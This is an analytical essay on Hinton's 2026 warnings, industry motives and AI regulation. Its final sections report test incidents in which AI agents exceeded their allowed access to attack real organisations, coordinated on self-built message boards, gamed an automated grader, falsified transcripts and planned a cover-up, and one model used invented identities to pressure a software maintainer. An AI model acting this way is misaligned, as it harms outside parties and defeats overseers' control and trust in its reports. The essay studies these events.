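If warnings are also good for business, they are weaker evidence than the admission in the worked example. Huang suggested in 2025 that Amodei's warnings serve his company, saying Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it." Quartz said Amodei's January essay read partly as a "positioning statement", and Andrew Ng accuses the large companies of spreading fear to suppress open-weight competitors.

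Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the case even though he believes Amodei is sincere. He thinks Amodei's concern comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions. Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He also argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, for instance by requiring its competitors to adopt tests it already runs.

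In the same invented example, a company that gains from sounding worried might issue grave warnings 50% of the time when its systems are unsafe and 40% of the time when they are safe. Its warning would raise an outsider's estimate that the systems are unsafe from 30% to only about 35%, compared with 63% for an admission that hurts the company.

Anthropic's share sale in November is some evidence that its warnings did it little financial harm. Kennedy reported that investors bought the shares despite Amodei's warnings. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told her that the sale felt to buyers like "the last plane out of Saigon", a last chance to make money before something worse happened, which would make the danger almost a reason to buy.

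But some warnings hurt a company's business much more than others. A chief executive can say that some future AI might be catastrophic without admitting anything about the product on sale, and can still give assurances about that product. An admission about a particular model is harder to explain as marketing. In the autumn, OpenAI shelved its latest model after tests raised doubts about whether it followed users' instructions and stayed within its permissions, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Holding back a finished model costs money, so that decision deserves much more weight than a general essay. Amodei's acknowledgement of incidents at Anthropic deserves a weight somewhere between the two, since the company had already disclosed them.

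Hinton doesn't dismiss the companies' warnings. According to Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, he called Amodei's September essay sensible and told Kennedy it was good that Anthropic at least talked about the dangers. But he was not convinced by the company's argument that it must carry on in case China gets there first. His distrust is therefore more selective than his remark in Las Vegas suggests, since he believes companies about the danger but doubts their claim that they should be the ones to manage it.

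### Why good intentions would not be enough

In his speech at the previous Ai4, in August 2025, Hinton criticised technology companies for trying to keep people "dominant" over "submissive" AI systems, Egan reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. "That's not going to work," Hinton said, because the systems would be much smarter than people and would find ways around it. He compared the systems' future power over people to that of an adult bribing a three-year-old with candy.

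The comparison explains why he expects the more intelligent side to win. The adult understands the situation better, which can be enough even if the child is careful and the adult means no harm. But control may not always require being smarter, since a locked door can hold a prisoner who is cleverer than the guard. Still, people have to design the restraints, and an agent that is good at finding flaws will look for the ones they missed. It is also hard to make an agent useful without giving it access to the outside world.

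Dong reported a more specific worry from Bengio, who thinks companies' attempts to correct their models' goals may only be hiding the problem, because training can reward models that cheat without getting caught. A company might then test an unsafe model honestly, get good results and announce in good faith that the model is safe.

In the worked example, the company calls 80% of unsafe systems safe, and the arithmetic is the same whether the company is lying or its tests are poor. The independent tester's much better figure assumes that its tests work. If Bengio is right about training, replacing the company with a tester that has no stake in the result would improve the figure by less than the example suggests.

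Hinton has expressed this doubt with varying confidence. In 2025 he said flatly that keeping AI submissive would not work. In September 2026, by Wood's account, he said that nobody knows whether people can keep systems smarter than themselves under control, that an honest estimate of the risk is well above 1% and well below 99%, and that it would be foolish to build such systems before solving the problem. The later claim is easier to defend, and it is enough for his case against the companies, because no company is in a position to promise control of such a system if nobody knows how to control it.

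### Testing, approval and the steering wheel

Hinton's proposals became stricter over the autumn. At Ai4, WAV Group reported, he had asked for a testing law. It would reduce the companies' information advantage by giving government the results, but the companies would still be evaluating their own work. By late September, Ma reported, he was asking for independent evaluators and said that the companies' own calls for a slowdown were better than nothing but not good enough.

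In October he went further and proposed requiring companies to prove to a regulator that a product is safe before releasing it. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) described this as an approval system like that of the FDA, the American drug regulator. According to IT之家, Hinton told the podcast Smart Girl Dumb Questions that a drug company must do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and that AI should face at least as high a standard.

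Replacing a disclosure rule with an approval rule shifts the burden of proof. A disclosure rule lets a company release its model unless someone finds a reason to stop it, while an approval rule treats doubt about the model as a reason to block release. Hinton gave a reason for preferring approval when he told Huang that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. By that standard, the outsider in the worked example should oppose release, because they still see a 27% chance that the system is unsafe after hearing the company's assurance.

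The proposal has a practical weakness, since a regulator would need to know what counts as proof. A drug trial measures whether patients get better or suffer side effects, but nobody has an equally accepted test for whether an agent will stay under control in situations its makers haven't thought of.

Requiring approval before release would also fail to prevent some of the events that alarmed Hinton, because the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer happened while people were testing the models. More testing without better containment could even lead to more break-ins. On 13 October, Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other scientists signed an open letter that addresses this problem more directly. Constantin reported that they called for an international organisation that would decide how securely developers must contain models with hacking abilities, and would keep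 a record of cases in which containment fails.

Hinton and the companies he distrusts now say they want similar things. Amodei also supports compulsory outside testing and a power to block releases, although he prefers the comparison with aircraft regulation. They mainly disagree about who should be in charge. Dong reported that Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere, told policymakers not to let the largest AI companies lead the rule-making.

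Amodei has invited outside evaluators to work inside Anthropic and compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are required by law and backed by heavy fines. He expects evaluators who share an office with much better-paid Anthropic staff to apply for jobs there eventually. If Anthropic paid them comparable salaries, they would depend on the company they were checking. Hinton's argument about motive therefore applies to the inspectors too, which suggests that public funding and legal powers matter as much as the quality of the tests.

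Hinton's comparison of regulation to a steering wheel understates how restrictive the regulation he supports would be. Ma reported that Hinton told the Atlantic the point of regulation was not to stop people developing things or getting rich from them. But a regulator that can refuse approval can slow development, and Kennedy places Hinton firmly among those who want to slow AI development. The comparison is a fair answer to the claim that all regulation merely holds progress back, but a less accurate description of his own position by October.

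### Making AI care about people

These measures would not resolve the doubt about method if AI became much smarter than its inspectors. For that case, Hinton proposes giving AI something like "maternal instincts". In his 2025 speech he said that a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. The baby gets its way because its mother cares about it, partly by instinct and partly because of social pressure.

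He also explained why such an arrangement might last. A very intelligent AI could perhaps rewrite its own goals, but most AI "mothers" wouldn't want to remove their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. Hinton usually worries about the subgoals an AI might develop, but here the subgoal of preserving its existing goals would help protect people. If training went slightly wrong, though, an AI that had learned a distorted form of care, such as keeping people safe by confining them, would have a reason to preserve that too. Any exceptions among the AI mothers could also be dangerous, given how powerful these machines would be.

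Hinton admits that he doesn't know how to build a caring AI. He wants researchers to work on the problem, so his proposal is closer to a research programme than to a safeguard the law could require. Outside testing would still be needed, because a company that said it had built a caring AI would have the same interest in being believed as one that said it had built an obedient AI.

Other researchers dislike Hinton's idea of giving AI maternal instincts. Li, an old friend of his, told Egan in 2025 that it was "the wrong way to frame it" and that people should never give up their dignity or their power to decide for themselves. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, agreed with Hinton that AI systems would keep trying to blackmail people and avoid shutdown, but wanted to build collaborative relationships between people and AI instead. The Taiwanese site TechNews reported that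 when Hinton returned to the idea at a New York conference in the spring of 2026, it set off an argument among cognitive scientists over whether AI is a new kind of being or only a tool for prediction. If it is only a tool, it may be unable to care about anyone.

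## How Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and others responded

Only Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li answered Hinton in person, since they shared the keynote stage with him. Ben Goertzel spoke to CNN at the same conference, but about the break-ins. Nearly everyone else whose views appeared alongside Hinton's that summer and autumn was reacting to the break-ins, a resignation at Anthropic or a dispute in Washington over open-weight models, rather than to his August remarks. Few of them considered his forecast of "lots of nasty cyberattacks", so any agreement with Hinton is mostly about control and motives.

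### Ng on the cost of fear

Ng accepts that AI brings security risks. He explained this most fully in The Batch, the newsletter of his teaching company DeepLearning.AI, two months before the keynote. He was writing about a June 2026 White House executive order that set up a voluntary system for developers to share frontier models with the government. Ng thought the order was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was much better than its predecessors at finding vulnerabilities in code. He expects such models to favour defenders eventually, because people who can find bugs easily can also fix them. Until then, well-funded attackers could exploit flaws that defenders haven't had the resources to find and patch. Ng called this "a legitimate risk" and the order a reasonable compromise.

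A period in which rich attackers find flaws before defenders do would probably bring some nasty attacks, so expecting such a period is close to Hinton's forecast.

Ng and Hinton disagree much more about extinction. Ng told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the odds of AI wiping out humanity were roughly one in 10 million over a century (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). Hinton has called a 10% chance within ten years not unreasonable, which is a million times higher and covers a much shorter period. Even severe cyberattacks over a few years could not settle a disagreement that large.

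On stage, Ng criticized exaggerated warnings about AI and those who profit from them. Buntz reported him as saying that leading labs spread fear to "drive laws that crack down on open-weight models", and that companies which had warned of extinction or mass job losses were now lobbying to keep AI closed. Ng had made a similar argument in 2023, when he told the Senate forum that large companies wanted rules that would "pull up the ladder" against new competitors. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), he added that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors.

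Ng also thinks fear itself does harm. He told the audience about a high school student who became depressed while using ChatGPT and wondered why she should bother learning to write as well as it did. Another student asked him which degree subject would still be relevant in three years. These are only anecdotes, and neither student seems to have been afraid of AI going rogue. They were discouraged by how capable it was, and an accurate account of AI's progress could discourage students just as much as an exaggerated one.

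Ng's argument about policy is stronger. In the June letter he compared AI with commercial hair braiding, for which many American states require hundreds of hours of training because of a small risk of lice or infection. He would prefer no regulation to rules like that, and he thinks the same will often be true of AI. The example shows that a real risk doesn't justify every rule aimed at it. But the comparison applies to AI only if the worst harms are minor or extremely unlikely, which Hinton disputes.

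Ng returned to the subject on 17 September, telling Bloomberg TV that extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was promoting them again for publicity and to shape regulation. By then the evidence fitted his theory less well. The new warnings had begun when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest, which a company would be unlikely to arrange for publicity. Constantin wrote that The Next Web's own reporting had found people imitating one another, with no sign of a coordinated campaign. Companies could still take advantage of fears they hadn't started.

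### Li on science and science fiction

Egan reported that Li objected to "doomerism" and "fear-mongering" but said that "total utopian talk" was no help either. Li called AI a powerful tool that would do harm if people used it badly. She wanted "science, not science fiction" in the public debate, and worried that it had become too extreme for anyone to make sensible decisions. "Fear does not help policymakers make rational policy," she said, and she thought journalists were partly to blame.

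Li applied this to the debate over open and closed models, which she considered a false choice. She pointed out that scientists mostly publish their nuclear physics research openly, while governments tightly control materials such as uranium.

It is hard to decide which ingredient of AI is dangerous. Advanced chips are somewhat like uranium because they are physical objects that few companies can make. But a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are easy to copy, and nobody can recall them after publication. If the danger lies mainly in the weights, the nuclear comparison is less useful than it seems.

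TechCrunch headlined its report on the panel "As AI safety concerns mount, three pioneers make the case for staying open". In the accounts by Buntz and WAV Group, only Ng clearly makes that case. WAV Group's listener records only one contribution from Hinton to the discussion of openness, when he interrupted to correct Ng's history of Google Brain.

Li also thought that the development of AI could not be reversed. She preferred targeted regulation in fields such as health care, finance and transport, which already have their own rules and regulators. These regulators know what harm looks like in their fields, while a new agency would have to learn it. They could also require banks and hospitals to improve their defences, which would help against cyberattacks whether or not a person had ordered them.

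But Li's approach would probably have missed the July break-ins, because no hospital or bank was using the agents yet, so no sector's regulator would have been responsible. The testing laws Hinton demands would apply to the developer, and the two kinds of regulation could easily coexist.

### Goertzel and Patel on the agents' character

Goertzel, who runs the AI company SingularityNET and helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", called the agents "amoral". He thought they had not gloated over cheating, because they "didn't know they're cheating". He concluded that developers must instil morals in AI and make it care about humanity, which is very close to Hinton's proposal.

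Later evidence supports only part of this. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, summarised an investigation published in late August, which found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. They planned the attack and attempts to cover it up on message boards they had built for themselves. Since they planned a cover-up, they evidently expected somebody to object, and it is hard to believe that they didn't know they were cheating. They may still be amoral in Goertzel's sense, because an agent can know a rule without caring about it.

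Jeetu Patel, an executive at the network equipment company Cisco, made a similar point elsewhere at Ai4. He compared today's AI agents to brilliant teenagers with poor judgement and no fear of consequences. The only account of this remark comes from WAV Group, whose writer connected it with Hinton's warning, so Patel may not have been replying to Hinton.

Patel's comparison is more comforting than Hinton's. In Patel's, people are the parents, who can set limits until the teenager matures. In Hinton's, from the year before, people are the three-year-old and the AI is the adult with the candy. Patel could be right about the agents of 2026 and Hinton about much more capable ones, but then the limits people set would work only for a while.

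### Which way money bends the message

Ng and Hinton both tell the public to discount what AI companies say about danger. Hinton thinks companies understate the danger to avoid regulation, while Ng thinks the leading labs exaggerate it so that governments will restrict their cheaper rivals.

Lobbying tests these theories better than speeches do, because it is aimed at specific policies. Companies should mostly oppose safety laws that would bind them if Hinton is right, while the leading labs should support laws that would hurt open-weight developers if Ng is.

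#### Open-weight models

A dispute in July 2026 came close to testing Ng's theory directly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Silicon Valley had been alarmed by the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American ones. Reports followed that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models. On 24 July a group of companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the government not to restrict open weights. PPC Land reported 77 organisations as initial signatories, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies by 2 August. The signatories argued that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them makes any failure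 more serious.

The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, which is not what Ng's theory predicts. Some of them may not have been keen to sign. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, noted that OpenAI and Google signed only after coverage had focused on their absence. ChinaTechNews' *Making sense of the panic over Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch item, mentioned reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied regulators with concerns about open Chinese models. This account is second-hand and gives no details. If the reports are correct, OpenAI was privately raising concerns about the same kind of model it was about to defend in public.

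By the time Ng spoke in Las Vegas, Anthropic was the only major company still holding out. Amodei had published a reply on 27 July in which he wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals or hostile governments. Instead he asked for three things:

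- tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China
- action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of somebody else's
- compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones

Masnick, unimpressed, summed up Anthropic's position in his headline as wanting to "ban everything that makes them good". The law firm Mishcon de Reya found the complaint about distillation hard to understand coming from an industry that had been sued for training on allegedly pirated books. It also noted that the models that broke into Hugging Face were not open-weight, so keeping a model closed does not guarantee safety.

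How the compulsory tests would affect open models depends on what they measure. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack would treat open and closed models alike. A test of whether a model's safeguards hold would be far harder for an open model to pass, because anyone who downloads it can remove them. Amodei himself wrote that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open models or monitor their use. A law requiring every capable model to have lasting safeguards could effectively ban capable open models without mentioning them. Ng could therefore be right about the effect of Anthropic's proposals even if Amodei is sincere about their purpose.

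Anthropic had taken a different position in June, when the government restricted its models. The Next Web reported that Anthropic switched off two models worldwide in response to an export-control order, the first aimed at particular AI models. Anthropic objected that other companies' models already offered the same capability. The signatories of the July letter argued similarly that a restriction takes a capability away only from people who obey the rules.

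#### Safety laws

Hinton's theory fits the evidence better here. The best-known fight was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to plan and test for catastrophic risks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. Ng also opposed the bill, which put him on the same side as most of the large companies he accuses of wanting regulation.

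In the June letter, Ng described intense lobbying in the other direction, by people using fear of extinction to push for laws that would impose heavy paperwork or make developers liable when others misuse their models. He didn't name the lobbyists. They may well have included AI companies, but campaigners with no commercial interest have asked for the same laws.

Lab employees described pressures closer to those Hinton has in mind. Deseret News (2026) collected comments from signatories of the July letter on slowing automated AI research. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that safety gets well-intentioned but brief attention "before it's right back to the race again". The sums involved are large enough to influence judgement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the share of the American stock market tied to expectations about AI at roughly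 40%.

Neither theory explains all of the companies' behavior. Most large companies have resisted strict safety laws, as Hinton would expect. Ng's theory fits Anthropic better than it fits the other labs, but even Anthropic has asked for tests that would bind its own models. A simpler explanation, that companies find a danger most convincing when the remedy would mainly restrict others, accounts for more of the evidence. It doesn't account for all of it, since several heads of AI companies now want limits on the whole industry, including their own companies.

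An argument about motives also cannot show how dangerous AI is. The break-ins would still have happened even if Ng had persuaded everyone to ignore the labs' warnings.

### The critics' own interests

Ng, Li and the other respondents also have business interests, and a fair reader would treat their claims with the same skepticism. Ng sells AI education, so he has a commercial reason to worry about anything that deters learners. The issue of The Batch that carried his June letter also advertised a course, made with the software company Red Hat, on running open-source models. The Current lists Li's present role at World Labs and her past role as chief scientist of AI at Google Cloud.

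| Who | Business | View that suits the business | Statement that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | AI courses | AI is worth learning; open models should stay free | AI's hacking ability is a legitimate risk |
| Li | An AI start-up | AI developers need few general rules | Silicon Valley celebrates automation too easily |
| Goertzel | An AI company | Other developers' models lack morals | None reported |
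| Patel | Network and security products | Agents need better guardrails | None reported |
| Jensen Huang of Nvidia | AI chips | Fear of AI is overblown | Labs that can't control their systems should shut down |
| Amodei | Closed AI models | Open models may be riskier | Closed models need compulsory tests too |

The last column deserves the most weight, for the same reason that a company's admission is stronger evidence than its assurance. Ng's acceptance of the cyber risk is more informative than his dismissal of extinction. Huang's remark, which TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should* (2026) reported in September, is striking because AI labs are among his best customers. But it applies only if labs can't control their systems, and Huang doesn't seem to believe that they can't.

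The open letter's backers also had interests of their own. Nvidia makes chips that can run anyone's model, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. Five days after the keynote, Meta released new open-weight models while Mark Zuckerberg criticised American "restrictions" that he said benefited foreign labs, according to Fortune's *Open Source*. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the researcher Yoav Artzi (2026) complained that self-interest on all sides had taken over the debate and kept it shallow, leaving little chance of steering AI's development.

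Some people hold a combination of views that neither Hinton's theory nor Ng's would predict. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, disclosed that he works for a company that serves open-weight models. He wants governments to stop frontier AI development because he fears it will produce systems nobody can contain, but he sees no need to ban open weights. His employer would presumably welcome both policies. Still, his position shows that a person can take rogue AI seriously without wanting the laws Ng worries about.

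### Reaction outside the hall

Some news outlets reported Hinton's August remarks. IBTimes UK's *'We Can't Outthink Them'* (2026), published the next day, presented the three companies' incidents as signs of a "rogue AI" era. Such coverage repeated his warning and added little evidence for or against it.

Security and software specialists mostly discussed the break-ins, and some had reached similar conclusions before Hinton spoke. On 4 August the software engineer Martin Fowler compared the break-ins to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, judged the companies' controls plainly insufficient. He quoted the programmer Simon Willison, who called testing models for their ability to attack computers "a spectacularly risky business". Both men criticised how the companies ran their tests, without relying on Hinton's theory about subgoals.

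Investigators' reports on the Hugging Face attack made the press more anxious. In a Fortune newsletter of 1 September, Kahn (2026) wrote that the reports should cause alarm and make all companies rethink how they secure agents. Two weeks later, Futrelle told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

Among other journalists, Thompson (2026) asked in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* why AI companies were building something they said might destroy the world. By November, Stokel-Walker (2026) had made a similar point to Ng's in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, arguing that large American labs were warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models eroded their commercial advantage. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, China called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic".

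The warnings coincided with commercial pressure, which suggests a link, but the break-ins became public in the same months, so the timing can't show whether the pressure or the break-ins prompted the warnings. On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. In their headline, they treated the companies' statements as sincere.

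#### Washington

Members of Congress demanded urgent action over the break-ins, AI Safety Newsletter reported, and by September some in both parties were promoting bills to restrict AI. President Trump opposed the bills. Dong reported that on 14 September he spoke out strongly against the growing calls for regulation, which came mainly from AI researchers and company heads after Coxon's resignation. Hinton had also called for regulation in a BBC interview four days earlier, but nothing in the report suggests that Trump was responding to him or to his August remarks.

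The President's adviser David Sacks had already attacked Amodei for wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks's remark is a version of Ng's hair-braiding argument. Ng had thanked Sacks in June for helping to keep the executive order reasonable. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, reported that even a milder draft order, under which frontier developers would regulate themselves, had stalled after circulating in the White House.

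The administration did accept some government control of AI. It had imposed the export order on Anthropic's models in June, and in July some of its officials were considering limits on Chinese models. But it resisted the general safety rules for American developers that Hinton was asking for.

#### Hinton's allies

Yoshua Bengio was the most prominent scientist to take Hinton's side, although he too was speaking about other events. He responded to Coxon's resignation on 9 September by saying that scientists inside the labs often notice risks months before the public sees a model, and that people should take these scientists' views very seriously. A month later he urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

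Bengio (2026), in *Bengio*, also described misjudging the danger himself. For a long time he played down colleagues' arguments that AI was unsafe, because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He called this motivated reasoning, because he had believed whatever let him carry on with research he enjoyed. The release of ChatGPT made the conflict too much for him.

His confession supports Hinton's view of which way interests bias judgement, and it adds a motive other than money. Researchers who love their work may underestimate its dangers even if they own no shares. However, this is one man's account of his own past, and Ng could answer that people who have staked their reputations on warnings have reasons to keep believing them.

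Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback, went further than Hinton had in August. Forbes Australia reported that in November, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worried that training teaches models to game their grading instead of helping people. His argument is about losing control of AI, so it only indirectly supports Hinton's forecast of more cyberattacks, many of which people would order.

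## Did the AI agents escape control, or were they badly contained?

Between 21 July and 5 August 2026, four organisations disclosed that AI agents they were testing had attacked outsiders, or had tried to. Only OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier to get online. Anthropic's and Meta's agents had internet access by mistake, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given its agents access on purpose. Hinton's warning that AI will get better at escaping control therefore rests mostly on the OpenAI case. The other three cases show how agents behave when they can already reach real targets.

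Much of the evidence about the agents' aims comes from their chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. These notes may be incomplete, but in several incidents the agents wrote explicitly about breaking rules.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an unreleased research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Each agent received one of the 898 exercises in ExploitGym, which require it to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag", a hidden string of characters that proves it got in. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It also left out the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that restrain its commercial agents, and its system for monitoring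 chains of thought was not running on these tests.

According to a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the trouble had begun two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent in training had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. Without being asked to hack anything, it tried to break into an internal service that supplies agents with software. Four days later, another agent used the same service to leave a note asking for a missing file. More agents found these notes and added their own, until the service had become a message board. By 26 May, agents were using it to reach the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

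On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service that held the board, and investigators then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the route they had used and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and within two days the agents had internet access and a new board.

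Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings. That is fair. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the board or understand its significance, but its own staff had found one eight days earlier.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one, collected passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. They also misused the accounts or rented machines of customers at two other services. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later.

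OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It started to suspect its agents after a 19 July alert about their attacks on OpenAI's own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials that investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them while dealing with its intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail. By then, nine days had passed since the first break-in and four since Hugging Face's public announcement. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

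### What METR found

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spend six days at its offices examining the agents' records. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The roughly 1,200 agents on the new board had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Until then, people had thought one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The research model powered about 95% of the agents involved.

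METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool an automated grader. They had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that the grader would check whether they had obtained each flag by the permitted method. Fortune (2026) had described them as looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, but METR found that they had worked out how to calculate the flags within hours of setting up the board. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the agents obtained the flags, so they could have passed by submitting the ones they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to the search for solutions as a motive, but agrees that the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

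Many of the agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions, which allowed them to use only the specified flaw. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then added, "Yet goal solution." Another held back because its task did not cover an outside company, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some refused to take part and called the attack unethical, but METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that more than 90% joined in.

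Hinton said the agents had conspired to deceive the human researchers. They certainly conspired, and an agent had falsified the record of actions in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, all in small trials. But wherever METR saw agents explain why they wanted to tamper with transcripts, they were trying to trick the automated grader, not people. This is only mildly reassuring, because the techniques could work on people too.

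Hinton also names self-preservation as a subgoal that agents develop, but this incident doesn't support that claim. Some agents ran experiments that wrecked their own chance of passing because the results would help the others, and some pressed agents with little computing budget left to volunteer. The agent that started the board handed its research to a newcomer with a larger budget. The incident does support Hinton's claim that agents pursue means to their goals, since they collected passwords, access and information useful for almost any purpose, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts.

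METR's conclusions have unusual limits. Its researchers couldn't read some 1,300 enormous transcripts in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They caught it making mistakes and expect that they missed others. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, which could also remove confidential material from the report. The researchers acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings. It would have been awkward for OpenAI to publish the main figures if they were wrong, and OpenAI's own report is no more favorable to the company.

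Nobody knows how far the agents would have gone. A large share of them, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running early on 12 July, and METR couldn't find out why.

### Anthropic, Meta and an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company had reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations. The models' task was to break into a fictional company's network and find a flag. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but it was online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that helps it run such tests. Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring it uses on its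 commercial models, although the models had still been through safety training.

Three models were involved, and they behaved quite differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In four runs it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised in each run that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.
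- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped software package to a public library, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. It had noted earlier that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
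- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

The earliest of these incidents dates from April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and found all three within a day. It notified the victims on 27 July and the public on 30 July. By then it had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

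Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and alignment means getting a model to act as people intend. The description fits the research model, which had false information about its surroundings and stopped after realizing the information was false. It fits Opus 4.7 much less well, because Anthropic says the model continued on the assumption that the real company was part of the challenge, but also reports that it reasoned that way in only two of the four runs.

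Meta's disclosure on 5 August was much less detailed. Irregular was again the testing partner whose mistake had put the model online, and the model exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cited a report in The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the victim's internal systems. Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed and involved no "sandbox escape". Reuters did not report when the break-in happened, how long Meta took to notice it, or which safeguards were off. Meta's statement was "very brief and vague" and did not name the hacked company, according to Huo (2026) in the NPR interview *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*.

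### The false identities in AISI's test

AISI deliberately gave the models internet access and had the developers' filters switched off, because it wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with the latest models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models to solve challenges on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for such tests. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

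In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Scientific American reported that AISI had never seen a clearer example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

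The activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI published its report a week later.

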